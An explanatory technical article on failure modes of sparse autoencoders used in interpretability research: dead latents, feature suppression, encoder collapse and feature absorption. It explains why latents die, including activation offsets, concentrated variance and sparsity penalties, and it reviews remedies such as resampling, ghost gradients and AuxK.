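# Dead latents, feature suppression, encoder collapse and feature absorption in sparse autoencoders

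## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and how can it fail?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. The SAE rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. Each entry has a corresponding unit called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent stands for one recognisable property of the text, such as being in French or starting with the letter S.

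SAEs are among the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. They also fail in ways that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call systematic in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Some latents never fire, others fire too weakly, and sometimes the whole set degenerates at once. In the subtlest case, feature absorption, a latent fires on most of the inputs it should cover but not on the rest, because a more specific latent fires on those instead.

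### Features, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs this list, called the activation vector. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, the list has 768 entries. Individual entries rarely have a clear meaning.

Most SAE work builds on the view, set out by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) in *Toy Models of Superposition*, that a network represents features, meaning properties of its input, as directions in the space of activation vectors. A French word beginning with S would then produce roughly the sum of a "French" direction and a "starts with S" direction, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. Elhage and colleagues found "feature" hard to define, and used one of three candidate definitions without committing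 to it. Not every property fits a single direction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe evidence that language models arrange days, months and years as circles in two-dimensional planes.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than it has dimensions. Because some of the directions overlap, a feature that is present makes the overlapping ones look slightly present too, which is called interference. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. When the features were present most of the time,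 the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Features can share the same number with little error if each is rarely present. Shi and colleagues show this with two independent features, one of which adds 1 to a shared number while the other subtracts 1. Reading positive values as one feature and negative values as the other fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each is present 5% of the time, this readout recovers about 95% of the variance of each feature. The best purely linear readout recovers 50%, however rare the features are.

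Superposition is also the reason an SAE has more latents than the activation vector has entries. Older methods such as principal component analysis find at most one direction per dimension, which is too few to give every feature its own. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) gave their SAEs for GPT-2 small between 3,072 and 24,576 latents, 4 to 32 times the length of the activation vector. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used up to 16 million latents for GPT-4. Researchers choose the number of latents, but nobody knows how many features GPT-4 represents.

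### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The encoder of an SAE turns an activation vector x into a code z, a list with one number per latent. The decoder turns the code back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

u = E x + b

z = σ(u)

x̂ = D z + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are learned offsets (biases), and σ is a sparsity rule that leaves most entries of the code at zero. The entries of u are the pre-activations, the values before the rule applies. Each latent has one row of E, its encoder direction, and one column of D, its decoder direction. A latent fires when its entry in the code is above zero, and its encoder direction helps determine when this happens. The latent then adds its decoder direction, scaled by its activation, to the reconstruction. Training does not force a latent's two directions to match, which matters for absorption.

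Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise the following loss, averaged over the activation vectors from a large body of text:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The squared length on the left is the reconstruction error. S(z) increases as the code becomes less sparse, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The two terms conflict because activating more latents can improve the reconstruction but makes the code less sparse.

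Classical sparse coding finds the best code for each input by solving a separate optimisation problem. An SAE instead computes every code with one pass through the same encoder, so *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) treats it as an approximation to the classical method. This shortcut, called amortised inference, makes it practical to process the 40 billion tokens on which Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE, but the encoder may miss the best code available for a given decoder.

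Four sparsity rules cover most SAEs in use. The original recipe takes σ to be a ReLU and S to be the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations. Counting the active latents would be a more natural penalty, but the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it. The L1 penalty has a different problem, because halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents. Researchers usually prevent this by holding every decoder direction at length 1, as Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead*. The L1 recipe is now mainly a baseline, according to Barez and colleagues.

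TopK drops the penalty and instead keeps the k largest pre-activations for each input, setting the rest to zero. The researcher therefore chooses the sparsity directly, and Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the common range for k. Bussmann and colleagues introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. In one of their SAEs, some inputs used a single latent while others used more than 80. After training, BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold instead, so that the code for one input no longer depends on the rest of the batch.

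JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Pre-activations above the threshold pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. In their version, Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalize the number of active latents directly. Because this count has no useful gradient, they train with an estimated one.

Under ReLU or JumpReLU, whether a latent fires depends only on its own pre-activation. Under TopK, it also depends on the other latents, so a latent with a large pre-activation is still set to zero if k others have larger ones.

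Researchers usually summarise a trained SAE with two numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the reconstruction captures. It is 100% for a perfect copy and 0% for an SAE that always outputs the mean activation vector. At a fixed number of latents, lowering L0 generally reduces explained variance, so researchers tend to compare SAEs by plotting one against the other. A good position on that plot does not guarantee meaningful latents. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input (k = 1) could reconstruct everything by covering the space densely with latents, and would still contain no interesting structure.

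### A parent and a child

Nobody has the true list of a real language model's features to check an SAE against, so *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) uses artificial data in which every feature is known. A simplified version with two features is enough to define all the failures. The two features have perpendicular directions of length 1. The parent feature, "starts with S", is present in 25% of inputs. The child feature, "snake", is present in 5%, always together with the parent, since "snake" starts with S. The activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present.

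Two latents can represent these data perfectly. The parent latent uses the parent direction for both its encoder and its decoder, the child latent uses the child direction for both, and all biases are zero.

| Input | Share of inputs | Activation vector | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not start with S | 75% | zero | 0 | 0 |
| Starts with S, not "snake" | 20% | parent direction | 1 | 0 |
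| "snake" | 5% | parent direction + child direction | 1 | 1 |

One latent fires on 20% of inputs and two fire together on 5%, so L0 is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30. The reconstruction error is zero and explained variance is 100%. The directions do not overlap, so if training reaches a different solution, interference cannot be the cause.

In the original experiment on feature absorption, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million activation vectors, using four features in 50 dimensions. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When the researchers made one feature a child of another, training settled on an absorbed solution instead.

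The two-feature data also show that a rare feature contributes little to explained variance. Without the child latent, the SAE misses the child direction on 5% of inputs, which gives an average squared error of 0.05 against a total variance of 0.235. Explained variance is still 79%, even though the SAE has lost one of the two features.

### The four failures

A dead latent never activates during a stated test window, which Gao and colleagues set at 10 million tokens. A dead child latent would have an activation of 0 even on "snake".

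Feature suppression, or shrinkage, means that when a latent fires, its activation is systematically lower than the feature's true strength. For example, a latent might fire on exactly the right inputs, but at 0.8 where the true value is 1.

In encoder collapse, the whole code degenerates. For example, all activations may shrink to zero, or the same few latents may fire on every input.

Feature absorption occurs when a general latent fails to fire on some inputs that contain its feature, because a more specific latent's decoder direction carries the feature on those inputs. For example, a latent for words starting with "s" might fire on "sun" and "silver" but not on "snake", because a latent specific to "snake" already carries the "starts with s" feature. The reconstruction can still be complete, so you can detect the fault only if you know which inputs the general latent should have fired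 on.

### Conflicting names

Authors disagree about what to call the units. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call them "features", while *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses "neurons", a word that Elhage and colleagues typically reserve for the coordinates of a network layer whose architecture singles those coordinates out. Shi and colleagues prefer "latents" because researchers still have to establish that a unit matches a feature of the network. Describing absorption requires separate words for the feature and the latent, because the feature is present while its latent is inactive.

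In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) call dead latents "feature starvation" and suppression "magnitude shrinkage". *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses "feature shrinking" and "feature vanishing". Definitions of "dead" also vary. Barez and colleagues also count latents that fire extremely rarely, with a rate below 0.01% as a possible cut-off, so their definition can give a higher dead fraction than Gao and colleagues' for the same SAE. An appendix to *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) at one point applies "dead" to a small set of units that fire on every example. Those are dense latents, which fire on a large share of all inputs, and the dead latents are the many unused ones. A few lines later, the appendix gives a more usual definition, absence from the top k for 5 million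 inputs.

The term "child" is also open to dispute. The artificial data is constructed so that one concept is a child of the other, but in the SAEs that *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* examines, no absorbing unit sits below its parent unit in a hierarchy of concepts. The paper concludes that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other.

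"Collapse" has the widest range of meanings. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for a training run whose final R², a measure of explained variance, is below 0.5 or whose reconstruction loss has diverged. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) uses it for dead latents, individual units that never activate. In *HiPACE*, Zhang (2026) describes absorption as a parent concept and its children collapsing into a shared direction. "Encoder collapse" has no settled definition either. Reserving it for collapse of the code as a whole at least distinguishes it from the death of individual latents and from absorption, in which the code can still reproduce every activation vector exactly.

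## Why do some latents never fire?

Dead latents are easy to count, because a latent that never fires is dead whatever it was supposed to represent. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. About 2% of the latents were dead in the SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead when they did nothing to prevent it, and in their larger SAEs a growing share of latents stopped firing partway through training. Dead latents still use memory and computation, and the reconstruction gets substantially worse.

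### The test window

Researchers disagree about how long a latent must go without firing before it counts as dead. Templeton and colleagues use a window of 10 million tokens, as do Gao and colleagues. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, test a trained SAE on 100,000 held-out examples and use a window of 256,000 during training. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses only 100 training steps for GPT-2 and 1,000 for Mistral. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies SAEs to medical search, counts a latent as dead only if it never fires on the training corpus or the training queries.

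The length of the test matters most for rare features. Suppose a latent fires on one token in a million, at random. It has a 90% chance of staying silent for 100,000 tokens, so a test of that length would usually count it as dead. Over 10 million tokens, the chance of silence is about 1 in 22,000. The shorter test therefore can't distinguish a latent that has learned a very rare feature from one that has learned nothing.

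Simon and colleagues checked their own window and found that the share of dead latents levels off by about 100,000 examples in language, vision and biology models. But their SAEs for real models usually had 8,192 latents, and an SAE with millions of latents has more room for rare features. Even with a window of 1 million samples, *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, found that some of its "dead" latents did fire, but very rarely.

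### Why a silent latent stays silent

Gradient descent changes each weight according to how a tiny change in that weight would affect the loss. For latent i, write eᵢ for the encoder direction, dᵢ for the decoder direction and L for the loss on one input. With the notation of the previous section, the gradients are:

gradient for eᵢ = (∂L/∂zᵢ) · σ′(uᵢ) · x

gradient for dᵢ = −2 zᵢ (x − x̂)

Here σ′(uᵢ) is the rate at which the activation zᵢ changes with the pre-activation uᵢ. If the latent is off, zᵢ stays at zero when uᵢ changes slightly, so σ′(uᵢ) is zero and both gradients vanish. The latent's entry in the encoder bias b gets no gradient for the same reason.

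Training adds up the gradients from a batch of inputs, so a latent learns something if it fires on even one of them, but nothing if it fires on none, however useful it could be. In the two-feature example with a dead child latent, the reconstruction error on "snake" would fall if this latent started to fire, but the gradient only measures the effect of tiny changes, and no tiny change turns the latent on.

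A latent may never fire because its pre-activation is negative on every input, so the ReLU always sets it to zero. Simon and colleagues call such a latent dead by ReLU. In a TopK SAE, a latent can also die by TopK, which means that its pre-activation is positive on many inputs but k other latents always have larger ones. JumpReLU latents don't compete directly in this way, but they can die if their pre-activations always stay below their learned thresholds.

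A larger k lets more latents fire on each input, so fewer tend to die. *Explanations that Transfer* trained SAEs with 9,216 latents on Gemini embeddings, which are vectors that each summarise a piece of text, and found that 29% of latents were dead at k = 64, 14% at k = 128 and 4% at k = 256. For SAEs with 3,072 latents trained on embeddings from another model, BGE, the share was 5% at k = 64 and about 1% at k = 128 and k = 256. The share of dead latents at a given k can therefore vary widely with the activations and the width of the SAE.

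### A constant offset in the activations

Simon and colleagues looked to the activations themselves for the cause of such differences. With the same SAE design, they got almost no dead latents on GPT-2, but 72% of latents were dead on AlphaFold3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The dead share also varied between layers of ESM3, a protein language model, from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

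In the layers with many dead latents, a few entries of the activation vector were large and stayed nearly the same on every token. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A new SAE starts with random encoder directions of length 1 and with all biases at zero. If a latent's encoder weight on the large entry is +0.01, that entry adds 10 to the latent's pre-activation on every input, and if the weight is −0.01, it subtracts 10. The rest of the vector typically changes the pre-activation by only about 1, so the first latent fires on every input and the second never fires.

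The same reasoning applies to any set of activations. Let μ be the mean activation vector. At initialisation, each pre-activation splits into two terms:

uᵢ = eᵢ · μ + eᵢ · (x − μ)

The first term is a constant shift, identical for every input. The second is the signal, which depends on what the input contains. To compare their sizes, Simon and colleagues define the outlier severity:

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖s‖

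where s lists the standard deviation of each entry of the activation vector. When γ is large, the shift outweighs the signal, and the random starting direction of a latent largely decides whether it can fire. Latents that point away from the mean never fire, and latents that point strongly towards it fire on every input. Only those roughly perpendicular to it still respond to the content.

### From outlier severity to a death rate

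In this picture, an encoder direction is a random unit vector in d dimensions, so its shift, which is its dot product with the fixed vector μ, is roughly normal, with mean zero and standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d. By the same argument, the signal on a typical input has a standard deviation of about ‖s‖/√d, so the shifts are γ times as spread out as the signals.

A latent with a negative shift survives if at least one of the N test inputs produces a signal strong enough to lift it above zero. Write Φ(v) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below v. The strongest of N signals is about C standard deviations above zero, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N). For N = 100,000, C is 4.26. A latent is dead if its shift lies below −C‖s‖/√d, and dividing by the spread of the shifts gives the share of latents for which this holds:

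P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

The number of dimensions cancels out, so the same formula applies to AlphaFold3, whose activation vectors have 384 dimensions, and to models with 4,096.

For TopK, a latent must reach the top k of n latents, which is harder than getting above zero. At high γ, the latents with the largest shifts win on almost every input. The bar is then the shift that only k of the n latents exceed, which lies t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) standard deviations above the average shift. Replacing zero with this bar gives:

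P(dead by TopK) ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42. At γ = 8, C/γ is 0.53, so the first formula gives Φ(−0.53), or about 30%, and the second gives Φ(1.89), or about 97%. At γ = 15, the results are about 39% and 98%.

| γ | Pre-activation always negative | Never reaches the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 30 | 44% | 99% |
| Limit for very large γ | 50% | 99.2% |

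The two columns overlap because a latent whose pre-activation is always negative never reaches the top 64 either. At γ = 8, about 67% of latents have a positive pre-activation on at least one input but still never reach the top 64. The first column can't exceed 50%, since a random direction is as likely to point towards the mean as away from it. The second column's limit is 99.2%, where the same 64 latents fire on every input and all the others are dead.

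The test window affects the result through C, but only slightly when γ is high. At γ = 8, raising N from 100,000 to 1 million inputs lowers the share of latents whose pre-activations are always negative only from 30% to 28%. Testing on more inputs reveals latents that fire rarely, but few of those that started far below zero.

### How well the formula fits

Simon and colleagues first tested the formula on artificial activations, where they could set γ directly. The activations had 50 dimensions, 100 known features and a constant offset in one entry. The share of dead latents always rose with γ. It followed the same curves whether the researchers changed the mean or the variation around it, which is good evidence that the ratio matters rather than either part alone.

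They then measured untrained SAEs on 454 combinations of model and layer, from 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a layer with a higher γ always has more dead latents. Rank correlation measures only the ordering, but the formula also predicted some of the values correctly. For example, AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and about 98% of latents were dead at the start on both.

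These correlations depend on Simon and colleagues' choice to rescale every token's activation vector to a common size before computing γ. Without rescaling, the correlation within DINOv3-7B, a vision model, is −0.61, so layers with higher γ appear to have fewer dead latents. Rescaling also has a justification besides the better fit. Making one token's vector ten times longer multiplies all its pre-activations by ten at initialisation, which doesn't change which latents win, but it can greatly increase the measured variation across tokens and so hide the offset.

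The formula predicts too many deaths by ReLU in some layers, mainly in ESM3 and a smaller protein model, ESM2-650M. At γ between 5 and 15, these layers had 5% to 15% fewer dead latents than predicted. The derivation assumes normally distributed signals, but these layers have more extreme values than a normal distribution would. In layer 29 of ESM3, the strongest of 100,000 signals was typically 8.0 standard deviations above zero, compared with about 4.3 for a normal distribution. The formula predicts that a latent with a shift of −6 standard deviations is dead, but a few extreme inputs make it fire.

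A larger limitation is that the language models tested were small. They were GPT-2, two sizes of Pythia and two of ModernBERT, all with fewer than about half a billion parameters. On every language model for which they trained SAEs, Simon and colleagues found settings that left no dead latents. The severe cases came from biology and vision models. It is therefore unclear how many of the dead latents in SAEs for large language models are due to an offset. Gao and colleagues saw 90% of latents die without countermeasures, but according to Simon and colleagues they had already subtracted the mean, so those deaths probably had another cause.

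### Recovery during training

An SAE should in principle be able to correct an offset. In the SAEs of Simon and colleagues, the encoder subtracts the decoder's bias c from the input before it does anything else:

u = E(x − c) + b

The constant shift of latent i, apart from its entry in b, is then eᵢ · (μ − c), which disappears once c equals the mean μ. All latents share c, so it keeps receiving gradients from the latents that still fire, and these updates can change the pre-activation of a latent whose own weights are no longer updating.

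Simon and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data for up to 2 million steps. At γ = 20, the latents that had been shut out of the top k revived within about 200,000 steps. They did so on nearly the same schedule when the researchers froze c, so this recovery doesn't depend on c learning the mean. At first, the latents that point towards the mean fire on every input, and their activations grow to reconstruct the mean. Once they have captured it, their activations fall again. This lowers the activation needed to reach the top k, so other latents can fire.

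During the drop, while the winners' activations fall, some latents also fall below zero and become dead by ReLU. At γ = 20, these new deaths cancelled about half of the revivals. At γ = 30, they cancelled almost all of them. Many latents went from dead by TopK to dead by ReLU, so the first share fell by 32 percentage points while the second rose by 31. AuxK, an auxiliary loss for reviving dead latents, prevents many of these deaths at moderate γ but not at high γ.

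Latents whose pre-activations are always negative recover much more slowly, because they can't revive until c moves toward the mean. With c frozen at γ = 20, they never revived. When c was learned, it moved more slowly at higher γ. At γ of 5 or less, c reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. At γ of about 20, it had reached only about 90% after 2 million steps, and at γ of 30 or more, only 50% to 70%. In the runs with γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of all latents were still dead at the end.

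c learns slowly for two reasons. First, a small change in an encoder weight has an effect proportional to the size of the input, while a change in c adds the same amount whatever the input. When the mean is very large, the latents can therefore capture it with small changes to their weights, but c has to move all the way to the mean. Second, the latents remove the error that would otherwise drive c towards the mean. At γ = 20, c learned about 99% of the mean in 120,000 steps when every latent was frozen, but only 87% after 1 million steps when the latents were learning too.

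The mean activation vector can be too far away for c to reach during training. Adam, the usual optimiser, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so at a learning rate of 0.0001 an entry of c moves by at most about 10 in 100,000 steps. AlphaFold3's mean activation vector has a length of about 80,000. On AlphaFold3, ESM3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, c had learned less than 0.3% of the mean after 100,000 steps.

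γ therefore predicts how many latents start out dead, but not how long they stay dead. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 have nearly the same γ, and both start with about 98% of latents dead, but the mean of the ESM3 layer is about 160 times shorter. After the same amount of training, 83% of the ESM3 latents were dead, compared with 98% for AlphaFold3. Starting c at the mean avoids having to wait for c to reach it during training.

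### Activations that vary in too few directions

Latents can also die without any offset. A latent's pre-activation varies only as much as the activations vary along its encoder direction. If nearly all the variation lies along a few directions, the latents that line up with them have by far the largest pre-activations. They fill the top k places on every input, so the others never fire.

The clearest case is Evo1, a model of DNA. Four directions out of 4,096 account for 99% of the variance in its activations. Simon and colleagues found that 96% of latents were dead in an untrained SAE. Subtracting the mean left no latents with always-negative pre-activations, but 73% of latents were still dead because TopK never selected them. After training, about 58% were dead.

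The researchers gradually evened out the variance across directions, and the share of dead latents fell steadily, reaching zero well before the variance was equal. This is strong evidence that concentrated variance kills latents in Evo1, since they changed only the activations and did no training in between. Correlation with a stronger latent can also kill a latent. Some latents with moderate variance died because their pre-activations rose and fell in step with those of a stronger latent, and so never overtook it.

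In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of this concentration in language models. They studied Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, whose activation vectors have 4,096 entries. The attention block in each layer moves information between tokens and adds its output to the residual stream, the running sum that carries information from layer to layer.

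To measure how evenly activations spread over the available directions, Wang and colleagues use the effective rank. They compute the singular values of the centred activations, which are proportional to the standard deviations along the principal directions, and divide each by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The effective rank is then:

exp(−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ)

The effective number of dimensions equals the total number if activations vary equally in all directions, and 1 if they vary in only one. It was about 60% of the total for attention outputs and about 90% for the residual stream. In a public collection of SAEs for the same model, those trained on attention outputs also had far more dead latents than those trained on the residual stream.

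Wang and colleagues then trained their own SAEs with three dictionary widths, meaning numbers of latents. With 32 active latents per input, these were the dead shares over 10 million tokens:

| Activations (effective rank) | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 attention output (2,351) | 84.8% | 90.3% | 94.0% |
| Layer 15 attention output (2,506) | 68.7% | 79.9% | 87.2% |
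| Layer 23 attention output (2,654) | 58.5% | 70.5% | 78.8% |
| Layer 7 residual stream (3,664) | 1.6% | 6.7% | 17.1% |
| Layer 15 residual stream (3,611) | 27.0% | 45.7% | 61.3% |
| Layer 23 residual stream (3,634) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.4% |

Wider SAEs had more dead latents in every row of the table. Allowing 128 active latents reduced the share of dead latents for the residual stream to below 0.5% at every width, but between 15% and 65% of the latents for attention outputs stayed dead.

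Effective rank separates attention outputs from the residual stream, but within each group it is only a rough guide to the share of dead latents, so something else must contribute. The three residual streams in the table have almost the same effective rank, yet with 65,536 latents their dead shares range from 1.4% to 61.3%. Among the attention outputs, layer 23 has a higher effective rank than layer 15, but with 128 active latents and the widest SAE, 53% of latents were dead at layer 23 and 37% at layer 15.

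Wang and colleagues say the causal mechanism is unresolved. The Evo1 result suggests a mechanism, but Evo1 is a far more extreme case than Llama's attention outputs. Wang and colleagues initialized all their SAE biases to zero, so an offset in the mean could account for some of the dead latents. Measuring γ on the same attention outputs would show whether this is likely.

### Latents that die during training

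Even an SAE that starts with every latent alive can lose many of them. One cause is a strong sparsity penalty. Suppose a latent in an L1-trained SAE fires, and its decoder direction has length 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to its activation is:

−2 dᵢ · (x − x̂) + λ

The first term is negative if a larger activation would reduce the reconstruction error. For a latent that has not yet learned a useful decoder direction, this term averages out to roughly zero, so λ pushes the activation down every time the latent fires, until it stops firing. The latent then gets no gradient and can't learn any further.

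The February 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* concludes that the L1 penalty suppressed a large group of latents in an earlier SAE before they found a useful direction. These latents fired extremely rarely. Their encoder directions were nearly identical, while their decoder directions looked random. Almost all of their encoder weight lay on a few of the language model's neurons that were weakly active across the whole dataset. The encoder input had a constant nonzero value on these neurons, so the weights acted as an additional negative bias. The researchers present the result as preliminary, but it fits the gradient above.

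Simon and colleagues saw the effect in Stable Diffusion 3.5. They subtracted the mean so that no latent was dead at the start, and trained ReLU SAEs with four strengths of the L1 penalty. At the highest strength, λ = 0.1, about 80% of the latents died during training.

The timing of the penalty may matter as well as its strength. Barez and colleagues list too strong a penalty early in training as a cause of dead latents. In the April 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, the penalty rose from zero to its full value over the first 5% of training, and fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end. That recipe also changed the initialisation and the form of the penalty, so the low figure can't be credited to the gradual start alone.

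High learning rates can also kill latents, because a single large update may push a latent's pre-activations below zero on every input. The evidence for this is less clear. Simon and colleagues write that on artificial data the learning rate alone raised the share of dead latents from near zero to over 90%, whether or not they had subtracted the mean. But the results they cite show fewer than 6% dead at every learning rate when the mean is subtracted. When it isn't, more than 84% were dead at every learning rate except the highest, the opposite of what one would expect if high rates killed latents.

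The optimiser can add to the problem by using past gradients. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares, and bases each update on the first divided by the square root of the second. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023) calls outdated averages stale momentum and describes how they harm networks with a TopK rule. Adam keeps changing a unit's weights after the unit stops firing, and a unit that drops out of the top k on every input gets no gradient to correct the error.

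A latent that starts firing again after a long silence can also receive an oversized update, which can easily silence it again. Wang and colleagues attribute the oversized update to momentum that accumulates while the latent is silent. Accumulation isn't needed to explain it, since the optimizer's running averages of the gradient and of its square both shrink towards zero while the gradients are zero. With the common settings that Wang and colleagues use (0.9 for the first average and 0.999 for the second), the first gradient after a long silence enters the first average at a tenth of its size and the second at a thousandth of its square. The optimizer divides the first average by the square root of the second, which is about 3% of the gradient's size, so the step is about three times the learning rate. With a steady gradient, the step is about equal to the learning rate.

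The experiments in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* also support this explanation. In networks trained directly on small images, the most units died with Adam and another optimiser, RMSProp. RMSProp made no changes to units that were already dead, so leftover momentum can't explain the deaths it caused. But like Adam, it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which makes the first step so large after a unit has been silent.

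## How can dead latents be prevented or revived?

A dead latent gets no gradient, so researchers have to supply one artificially, overwrite the latent's weights, or initialize training so that fewer latents die. They tried all three between 2023 and early 2025, mostly on language models and without a clear explanation of why latents died. Work from 2026 explains why the same remedy can succeed on one model and fail on another.

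### Resampling

Anthropic introduced resampling in 2023. At intervals during training, the researchers look for latents that have stopped firing and overwrite their weights, so that they respond to inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) still uses a version of it, which works as follows:

1. Find the latents with no recorded activations.
2. Pick a random input for each one and compute the residual x − x̂, the part of the activation vector that the SAE missed.
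3. Scale the residual to length 1 and make it the latent's decoder direction.
4. Set the encoder direction to the same vector at a tenth of the length, and the latent's encoder bias to zero.

In the two-feature example with a dead child latent, the SAE reconstructs only the parent direction on "snake", so the residual is the child direction. A latent reset to this residual fires at 0.1 on "snake" and at 0 on everything else, and training can then strengthen it. But a randomly drawn input is "snake" only once in 20 draws. The original version favours inputs with a high loss, so it would always pick "snake". However, it copies the whole input instead of the residual, so the new latent would point halfway between the parent and child directions and would also fire on other words that start with S.

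The short encoder direction makes the latent fire only weakly at first, which limits the disruption to the rest of the SAE. In a TopK SAE, it may also keep the latent from firing at all, because k other latents can have larger pre-activations. The same can happen in a JumpReLU SAE if the small pre-activation falls below the latent's old threshold.

By January 2024, Anthropic had found that more than half the latents in very large SAEs could easily be dead even with resampling. Resampling worked better at a smaller scale. Gao and colleagues resampled their ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 small four times during training and ended with few dead latents.

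### Ghost gradients

In the same January 2024 update, Anthropic proposed ghost gradients, which give dead latents an artificial gradient throughout training. A latent counts as dead for this purpose if it hasn't fired for 2 million tokens. Each training step then has an extra part:

1. Compute the residual as usual.
2. Run the SAE again with only the dead latents, replacing the ReLU with an exponential, so that latent i has the activation exp(uᵢ).
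3. Scale the combined output of these latents to half the length of the residual.
4. Compute the squared error between this output and the residual, rescale it to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total.

This works because the exponential's value and slope are positive everywhere, so a latent gets a gradient even when its pre-activation is negative. Because step 3 makes the output shorter than the residual, the gradient tends to push the pre-activations up until the latents fire.

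Anthropic reported "very few (often zero!)" dead latents. The SAEs performed at least as well as resampled ones with the same number of live latents, but needed roughly twice the computation.

Anthropic soon became less confident in ghost gradients. In February 2024, it reported that they helped a lot on one-layer models but had made little difference in its first experiments on larger ones. It had also found that a bug was marking every latent as dead at the start of training, and that this improved the training loss. In March, it wrote that bug fixes and other changes had superseded several of its earlier improvements.

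Anthropic's April recipe left fewer than 1% of latents dead without resampling or ghost gradients. It raised the sparsity penalty gradually and started each latent's encoder direction equal to its decoder direction. The team reported scaling this recipe to several million latents "without issues". But a far larger share of latents was dead in the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet the same year, even in the one with 4 million latents.

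Ghost gradients also do little to revive latents when an offset in the activations has pushed their pre-activations far below zero. Simon and colleagues suspect that the exponential is the cause, since exp(−1) is 0.37 but exp(−10) is only 0.00005. The scaling in step 3 restores the size of the combined output but doesn't even out the latents' contributions to it. If one dead latent has a pre-activation of −1 and another −10, the first gets a signal about 8,000 times as strong, other things being equal.

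### AuxK and aligned directions

Gao and colleagues used a cheaper auxiliary loss, AuxK. Among the latents that are dead at that point in training, it selects those with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them. These latents produce a reconstruction ê of the residual e = x − x̂, and the full loss becomes:

‖x − x̂‖² + α ‖e − ê‖²

with α usually 1/32. The selected latents now affect the loss, so they get a gradient towards whatever the live latents missed. AuxK reuses the pre-activations from the main pass, so it adds only about 10% to the cost of training.

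Gao and colleagues also initialized each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, as in Anthropic's April recipe. A new latent then adds back the direction it detected, so it can be useful from the first training step. If the two directions were unrelated, the latent would detect one direction and add another, which is as likely to increase the reconstruction error as to reduce it.

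In SAEs with 2 million latents for GPT-2 small, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. Combining the AuxK loss with an encoder initialized parallel to the decoder produced most of the reduction in dead latents. In the SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4, 7% were dead, which is still more than a million latents.

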